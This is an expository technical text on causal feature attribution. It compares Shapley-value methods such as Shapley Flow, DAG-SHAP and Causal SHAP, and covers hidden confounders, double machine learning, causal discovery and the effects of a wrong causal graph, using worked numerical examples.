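A single number per feature can't show how the feature's effect reaches the outcome. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives a noiseless example in which X2 = 2X1, X3 = 3X1 and Y = 5X1 + X2 + X3. When X1 rises from 0 to 1, Y rises from 0 to 10. Of this increase, 5 comes directly from X1, 2 through X2 and 3 through X3. Methods that credit features divide the 10 in different ways.

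| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| do-Shapley | 7.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) assign credit to the arrows of the causal graph rather than to its variables. They measure an arrow's contribution by switching it off, so that the variable it points to keeps receiving the baseline value of its cause. Because an arrow's effect can depend on which others are on, they average it over different orders of switching the arrows on. They use only orders that give an arrow the same credit regardless of how much of the graph the analyst treats as part of the model.

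In the example, the three arrows into Y get 5, 2 and 3, which are the marginal values. The three arrows out of X1 also get 5, 2 and 3, and their total of 10 is the asymmetric value of X1. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that the two methods differ only in where they assume the model begins. Marginal values treat everything before the final arrows as input, while asymmetric values treat everything after the root causes as part of the model.

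Arrow credits can be added up only within one cross-section of the graph at a time. Adding up the arrows out of every feature gives 10 for X1, 2 for X2 and 3 for X3, which total 15 because the effects that pass through X2 and X3 are counted twice. Keeping the arrows separate shows when a feature has opposite effects. On income data, Wang and colleagues found that age looked unimportant under other methods but had effects of opposite sign along different arrows.

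*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduced recursive Shapley values. The method starts at the root causes and divides the change in the outcome among them. It then divides each variable's share among its outgoing arrows and continues down the graph. All the credit that flows into a variable must also flow out of it.

Singal and Michailidis show why recursive Shapley values are useful when effects interact. Suppose that X2 = X1 and Y = X1 × X2, and X1 rises from 0 to 1, so Y does too. The natural direct effect, which partial dependence plots measure, is zero because X2 stays at 0. The natural indirect effect is also zero because the direct arrow still carries X1's old value of 0. Together they explain none of the change in Y, whereas recursive Shapley values give ½ to the direct route and ½ to the route through X2. The paper proposes using these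 credits in fairness audits, where an auditor could add up the credit on the arrows that carry unfair effects of race or sex.

Recursive Shapley values explain only changes that begin at the root causes. In the bike chain, the season explains only 2 of the day's 6 extra degrees, and the other 4 are the temperature's own contribution. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that both recursive Shapley values and Shapley Flow fail to credit such contributions properly. Their method, DAG-SHAP, also switches arrows on one at a time, but each arrow passes on the feature's full observed value, including the part that its causes don't explain. Arrows into a feature must be switched on before arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows.

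For example, suppose a model computes f = X1 × X2, where X2 equals X1 plus a contribution of its own, and all of these values are normally 0. In the case to explain, X1 is 1 and X2 is 2, so the output is 2. Three orders are possible.

| Order of arrows | X1 → X2 | X1 → f | X2 → f |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → f, X2 → f | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → f, X1 → f | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| X1 → f, X1 → X2, X2 → f | 1 | 0 | 1 |
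| Average credit | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

X1 gets 4/3 and X2 gets 2/3. Asymmetric Shapley values would give each feature 1, because X1 would always enter before X2. do-Shapley values would give X1 1.5 and X2 0.5.

Sun and colleagues object that do-Shapley values set X2 to 2 even in orders where X1 has not yet changed, although part of that 2 came from X1. As with asymmetric values, the disagreement is about which effects an explanation should count, not about a back-door error.

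Their experiments don't settle the question either. To get a benchmark, they split each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, then summed the copies' asymmetric causal values. DAG-SHAP works in a very similar way, so it was almost certain to come closest to the benchmark. Its average error on synthetic data was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for marginal values and 58.8 for causal ones. On census income data its error was 0.12, against 0.21 for causal Shapley values, the next best method. The tests left out Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values, the two methods most like DAG-SHAP.

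The experiments show that crediting arrows is feasible for larger graphs. With 100 features and 200 arrows, DAG-SHAP took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads to explain one prediction from 128 sampled orders. Two such runs differed by about 5 percent on average.

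## What if the causal graph is uncertain or a common cause is hidden?

Methods that set features in the world need a causal graph, and they usually need measurements of the common causes too. Analysts often have neither. Suppose a hidden variable U and some noise ε are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and

X = U + ε, Y = U

X has no effect on Y, but U accounts for half of the variance of X. The best estimate of U when X = x is therefore x/2, and a model trained on X predicts x/2 for Y. Observing X = 2 raises the expected Y to 1, while setting X to 2 leaves it at 0. U is the only variable between X and Y on the back-door path X ← U → Y, so no other measured feature can block the path.

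A noisy measurement of U helps only partly. If W is U plus separate noise of variance 1, the best prediction of Y is (x + w)/3. The slope on X falls from 1/2 to 1/3, not to 0.

More data doesn't help either. Consider a second process, in which X has variance 2 and does affect Y:

Y = X/2 + noise with variance 1/2

In both processes X has variance 2, Y has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Because everything is normally distributed, the two processes produce identical data. But raising X by one unit has no effect on Y in the first process and raises Y by 1/2 in the second. Any other effect, including a negative one, would also fit the data, given a suitable choice of how strongly U affects each variable.

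The effect of X is therefore not identifiable if the graph contains both the hidden cause and an arrow from X to Y. If the analyst could rule out the arrow, they would know that the effect is zero.

### When a hidden cause does no harm

Some effects are identifiable despite a hidden common cause. Suppose U affects both X and B, and X affects B only through A:

X = U + noise, A = X + noise, B = A + U + noise

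All the noise is independent with variance 1. The real effect of X on B is 1, but the slope of B on X is 1.5 because U raises both. The analyst can find the real effect without measuring U by using front-door adjustment, which multiplies two slopes. The first is the slope of A on X, which is 1. It is unconfounded because the only other path between A and X runs through the collider B. The second is the slope of B on A among cases with equal X, which is also 1. It is unconfounded because holding X fixed blocks the path A ← X ← U → B. The product is 1, which matches the real effect.

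In the second test by Parafita and colleagues, a hidden variable affects X and B, X affects B only through A, and B affects the outcome through C. Their do-Shapley estimates were the same as when they had measured the hidden variable. Marginal Shapley values gave too much credit to C and to another feature, Z, and too little to A and B. As in the first test, the models had the correct graph, which here includes the place of the hidden variable. The researchers had to leave out one of their neural models because it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

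### When no formula exists

In Parafita and colleagues' test, X and B share a hidden cause but no arrow runs from X to B, so the test also meets the condition Jung and colleagues proposed for do-Shapley values. A graph that fails the condition may still have identifiable values, so it needs a fuller check. No formula exists when a feature and the outcome share a hidden cause and also have an arrow between them.

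Suppose that, in the salary example, ambition affects both seniority and salary, and the firm has no record of it. The analyst can still calculate the effect of setting age or education with the same formulas as before, but no formula gives the effect of setting seniority from the firm's records. As a result, the analyst can't calculate the do-Shapley values of any of the three features, because each value is an average that includes effects of setting seniority.

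Parafita and colleagues recommend that the program stop with an error as soon as it reaches a coalition whose value is not identifiable, because the fitted causal model would otherwise return an arbitrary number. It would also help if the program named the feature responsible and reported the effects that are still identifiable.

It could give a range for the others. In the firm, 35 percent of employees are senior, and 78.8 percent of these have a high salary, so 27.6 percent of all employees are both senior and highly paid. Promoting everyone would change nothing for the senior employees. The other 65 percent might all have high salaries after a promotion, or none might. The expected outcome of promoting everyone therefore lies between 0.276 and 0.926. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions or an experiment.

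### A simulated company with known effects

Jung and colleagues took their customer retention example from *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software documentation. Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They trained an XGBoost model on eight features and compared its SHAP values with the true effects, which they could compute by changing one feature in the simulation.

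The training data lacked two important variables, how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they encounter. Need affects renewal far more than anything the company does. In the simulation's equations, one extra unit of need (about one standard deviation) adds 1.26 to the log odds of renewal, while raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50 percent adds only 0.175.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason |
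|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | It is independent of the other features and the hidden variables |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too small | The model gives much of the credit to interactions, a mediator |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | It is a proxy for monthly usage and time since the last upgrade |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
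| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Salespeople give larger discounts to customers with less need |

SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and number of bugs reported as the three most important features. Two of them have no effect on renewal, and the third appeared to have the opposite of its real effect. A manager who acted on these results would cut discounts, buy more advertising and perhaps treat bug reports as a good sign.

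The model is still fine for forecasting revenue, because customers who report bugs do renew more often. Choosing another value function would not remove these errors, because the model uses ad spend and bug reports to predict renewal. Even causal Shapley values of the model's output would credit ad spend, since changing it changes the prediction.

### What double machine learning can repair

Dillon and colleagues then used double machine learning, which appeared earlier as a way to estimate coalition values, to estimate the average effect of a single feature. Their version has three steps:

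1. Train a model to predict the feature from its possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Regress what the second model failed to predict on what the first failed to predict.

In the example at the start, suppose the analyst had measured U. Subtracting the part of X that U predicts leaves ε, and subtracting the part of Y that U predicts leaves nothing. The slope in step 3 is then 0, which is correct. If U is unmeasured, the analyst can't subtract these parts, and the slope stays at 1/2.

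Ad spend is like the case where U is measured, because only monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade affect it, and the company records both. Controlling for all the other features, double machine learning found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (P = 0.85), which is weaker than evidence of no effect. In the simulation, usage and the last upgrade determine ad spend except for a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, so ad spend has little independent variation from which to estimate its effect.

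Discount is like the case where U is hidden, because none of the other seven features fully captures product need. Double machine learning still estimated a large negative effect of Discount when it controlled for all seven.

Dillon and colleagues recommend randomised experiments here. If the company assigned discounts by lottery, the discounts would no longer depend on need. Partial randomness can also help. A company can't force customers to try a new feature, but it can email a random selection of them to encourage it, then use the email to estimate the feature's effect. If only customers who spend over $5,000 a month receive a benefit, the company can compare those just above the threshold with those just below it. If it introduces a treatment to different groups at different times, it can compare how their outcomes change.

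In the simulation, each extra sales call adds about 0.035 to the log odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through interactions with the customer and 0.126 by increasing product need. Controlling for interactions would remove the 0.105. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect, because nothing else in the graph affects how many calls a customer gets.

An analyst without the graph may not know whether a feature like interactions is a mediator or a confounder. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for it. They argue that controlling for a mediator by mistake tends to hide real effects, while failing to control for a confounder tends to create false ones. But this overlooks colliders, such as bug reports in their own graph. Encountering bugs and needing the product both increase bug reports. Heavy users encounter more bugs, so among customers with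 equal numbers of reports, heavier use is a sign of less need. Controlling for bug reports therefore adds a false association between usage and renewal.

### Can the data supply the graph?

*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) treats explanation as a causal problem, in which an analyst must discover what causes what before explaining an outcome. This is convincing for claims about the world, but there is much less to discover about a program's response to its inputs, because the inputs cause the output by construction.

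The data often cannot settle the direction of an arrow. If two variables are normally distributed and have a linear relationship, either could be the cause. A third variable sometimes helps. Suppose X and Z are associated, but become independent once M is known. Three graphs fit this pattern:

- X → M → Z
- X ← M ← Z
- X ← M → Z

*The Attribution Impossibility* counts only two. The collider X → M ← Z can be distinguished from all three because its X and Z are independent until someone conditions on M.

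Causal discovery algorithms use such patterns. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes the connection between any two that are independent, either on their own or given some of the others. It then identifies the colliders and infers which other arrows must follow from them. Where several graphs fit equally well, it leaves the connections without a direction.

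The PC algorithm assumes that the statistical tests are right, that no two effects cancel out exactly and that there are no hidden common causes. If a hidden variable affects two features, PC will connect them as though one caused the other. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani et al., 2025) instead learns graphs that allow for hidden common causes of the features. These graphs can separate features that influence a model's predictions from features that are only associated with the predictions.

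Other algorithms give every arrow a direction but require stronger assumptions. One of them, DirectLiNGAM, assumes linearity, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes. Bucur describes work by Wang, Zhang and Fu that used it to obtain a complete graph for causal Shapley values. Martin and Haufe also used DirectLiNGAM.

### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine causal discovery and attribution in one procedure. PC learns the graph. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow, considering the different graphs that PC could not tell apart. The method then calculates causal Shapley values φ_i by simulating interventions on the graph, and weights each one by

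γ_i = |W_i| / Σ_j |W_j|

where W_i is the estimated total effect of feature i on the outcome. Finally, it multiplies all the results by a common factor so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

If the causal graph is correct, a feature with no causal path to the outcome has weight W_i = 0, so it gets no credit even if the model relies on it. But the causal Shapley values already reflect how much each feature matters, so weighting them counts that importance twice.

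One of Ng and colleagues' simulations shows the problem. In the simulation, lung cancer risk is 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress plus noise, and smoking and stress are independent. Suppose a model has learned this equation exactly, and a person's smoking is 1 above average and their stress is 2 below average.

| | Smoking | Stress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | 2 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| After weighting by 0.625 and 0.375 | 1.25 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
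| After rescaling to the right total | −1.43 | 1.03 | −0.4 |

The weighted credits add up to a positive number, but the prediction is below average, so the rescaling reverses both signs. Heavy smoking now seems to lower the risk of cancer. Ng and colleagues prove that making a model more sensitive to a feature can't reduce the feature's credit before rescaling, and they state that this also holds afterwards. This example is an exception to the second claim, because a model that ignored smoking would give it a credit of 0, which is higher than −1.43.

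Causal SHAP did well in the reported tests. In the lung cancer data, smoking and stress increase coffee drinking, which has no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee an attribution of 0, while Kernel SHAP, a standard version of SHAP, gave it 1.95. The benchmark for smoking and stress was ordinary SHAP applied to a model without coffee.

| | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 5.22 | 0.25 | – |
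| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |

In a second simulation, where diet and sleep affect heart disease through body mass index, Causal SHAP again had the smallest error of the six methods. But it gave sleep a score of 2.24 when the benchmark was 3.64, and the comparison left out body mass index.

The evidence from real data is thin. Ng and colleagues used records of irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, and added features to a model in the order each method ranked them. A good ranking should make the predictions accurate with few features. They scored how well the model separated patients with and without each condition, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Causal SHAP and conditional Shapley values both scored 0.859 for irritable bowel syndrome. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.627 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.626. These differences are much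 smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.02. A method can also do well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they cause anything.

### Can a wrong graph be worse than none?

Suppose an analyst of the salary data believes that seniority helps people get degrees, when in fact degrees help them get senior positions. The analyst's causal graph has that arrow reversed but is otherwise correct. The table below shows the attributions for the older, senior graduate. The last column is the sum of the absolute errors in the three attributions.

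| | Age | Education | Seniority | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do-Shapley values, correct graph | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.111 | 0 |
| do-Shapley values, one arrow reversed | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.185 | 0.149 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.281 |

Here, using the wrong graph gives worse results than conditional values, which need no graph, but better results than marginal values. It also puts seniority above education, an error that conditional values avoid.

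The reversed arrow makes the analyst treat seniority, a mediator, as a confounder and adjust for it when estimating the effect of education. This removes the part of the effect that runs through promotion, so the estimated value of granting degrees falls from 0.799 to 0.705. The reversed arrow also makes education look like a mediator of seniority's effect, when it is a confounder. Promotions then seem to produce degrees, which raises the estimated value of promoting everyone from 0.588 to 0.760.

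Mistaking a collider for a confounder can do more damage. In the earlier linear example, the true effect was 0.5, but adjusting for the collider gave an estimate of −0.25. An analyst with no graph who compared X with Y without adjustment would have found the right answer.

The analyst can detect some of these mistakes from the data. Deleting the arrow from age to education would imply that the two are independent, yet 75 percent of older employees have degrees, compared with 25 percent of younger ones. But the graph with the reversed arrow can reproduce the salary data exactly, so no test on those data can reject it. Adding an unnecessary arrow is usually safer, as long as the causal order is right and no common causes are hidden, because with enough data the analyst will estimate its strength as close to zero.

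Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph. When they used it to explain diabetes in a 2015 health survey, they drew the graph from common sense and warned readers not to treat the medical conclusions as rigorous.

Analysts who are unsure about an arrow can calculate the attributions both ways. In the salary example, age gets 0.132 or 0.141, so its credit hardly depends on the disputed arrow. Education's credit ranges from 0.168 to 0.256 and seniority's from 0.111 to 0.207, so analysts can't tell from the data which matters more. Averaging the two graphs would hide this uncertainty. Ng and colleagues leave combining several possible graphs to future work.

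### Measuring confounding feature by feature

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use Shapley values to find out which measured variables cause the most confounding. Their method applies to a treatment that people either receive or don't. For each set S of variables recorded before treatment, they calculate the remaining bias:

bias(S) = difference in outcomes after adjusting for S − difference after adjusting for everything measured

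Both differences compare treated with untreated people. A variable's Shapley value is the average amount of bias that adjusting for it removes.

In the earlier drug trial, adjusting for sex turned an apparent loss of about 5 percentage points into a gain of 5. The bias was therefore about −10 points, and sex gets all of it because it is the only variable. With several variables, researchers could use the credits to see which ones they most need to record in the next study.

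Confounding can be present even when the total bias is zero. If age raises the apparent benefit of a drug by 4 points and income lowers it by 4, the total bias is zero, but the variables get credits of 4 and −4. A single variable can also get zero credit because its contributions cancel across different sets.

The method assumes that adjusting for everything measured gives the right answer, so it can't detect hidden confounders. At the retention company, it could divide up the confounding from recorded features, but it would miss any additional confounding from product need.

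### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features cause another problem, which is easy to confuse with confounding. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after another. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that feature rankings were unstable in this way in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

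Its main theorem, which has a machine-checked proof, is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if one model gives feature 1 more credit than feature 2 and another does the reverse. A faithful ranking matches the attributions of each model, a stable one is the same for every model, and a complete one has no ties. A stable and complete ranking has to rank one feature above the other, so it will be wrong about one of the models. The paper recommends averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and accepting ties.

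A further theorem extends this to conditional Shapley values, but only for features with equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. If the effects differ enough, the ranking can become stable, but the paper's experiments don't establish how large the difference must be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table gives a 48 percent chance that two models rank them differently, and another gives zero. The experiments also used SHAP's "interventional" setting, which calculates marginal values, so they did not test the theorem directly.

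These theorems are about whether models agree with one another, which doesn't establish whether a feature has an effect. Averaging many models can't remove confounding. In the example with the hidden variable U, every model trained on enough data predicts x/2, so X gets the same credit each time, although changing X would not change Y.
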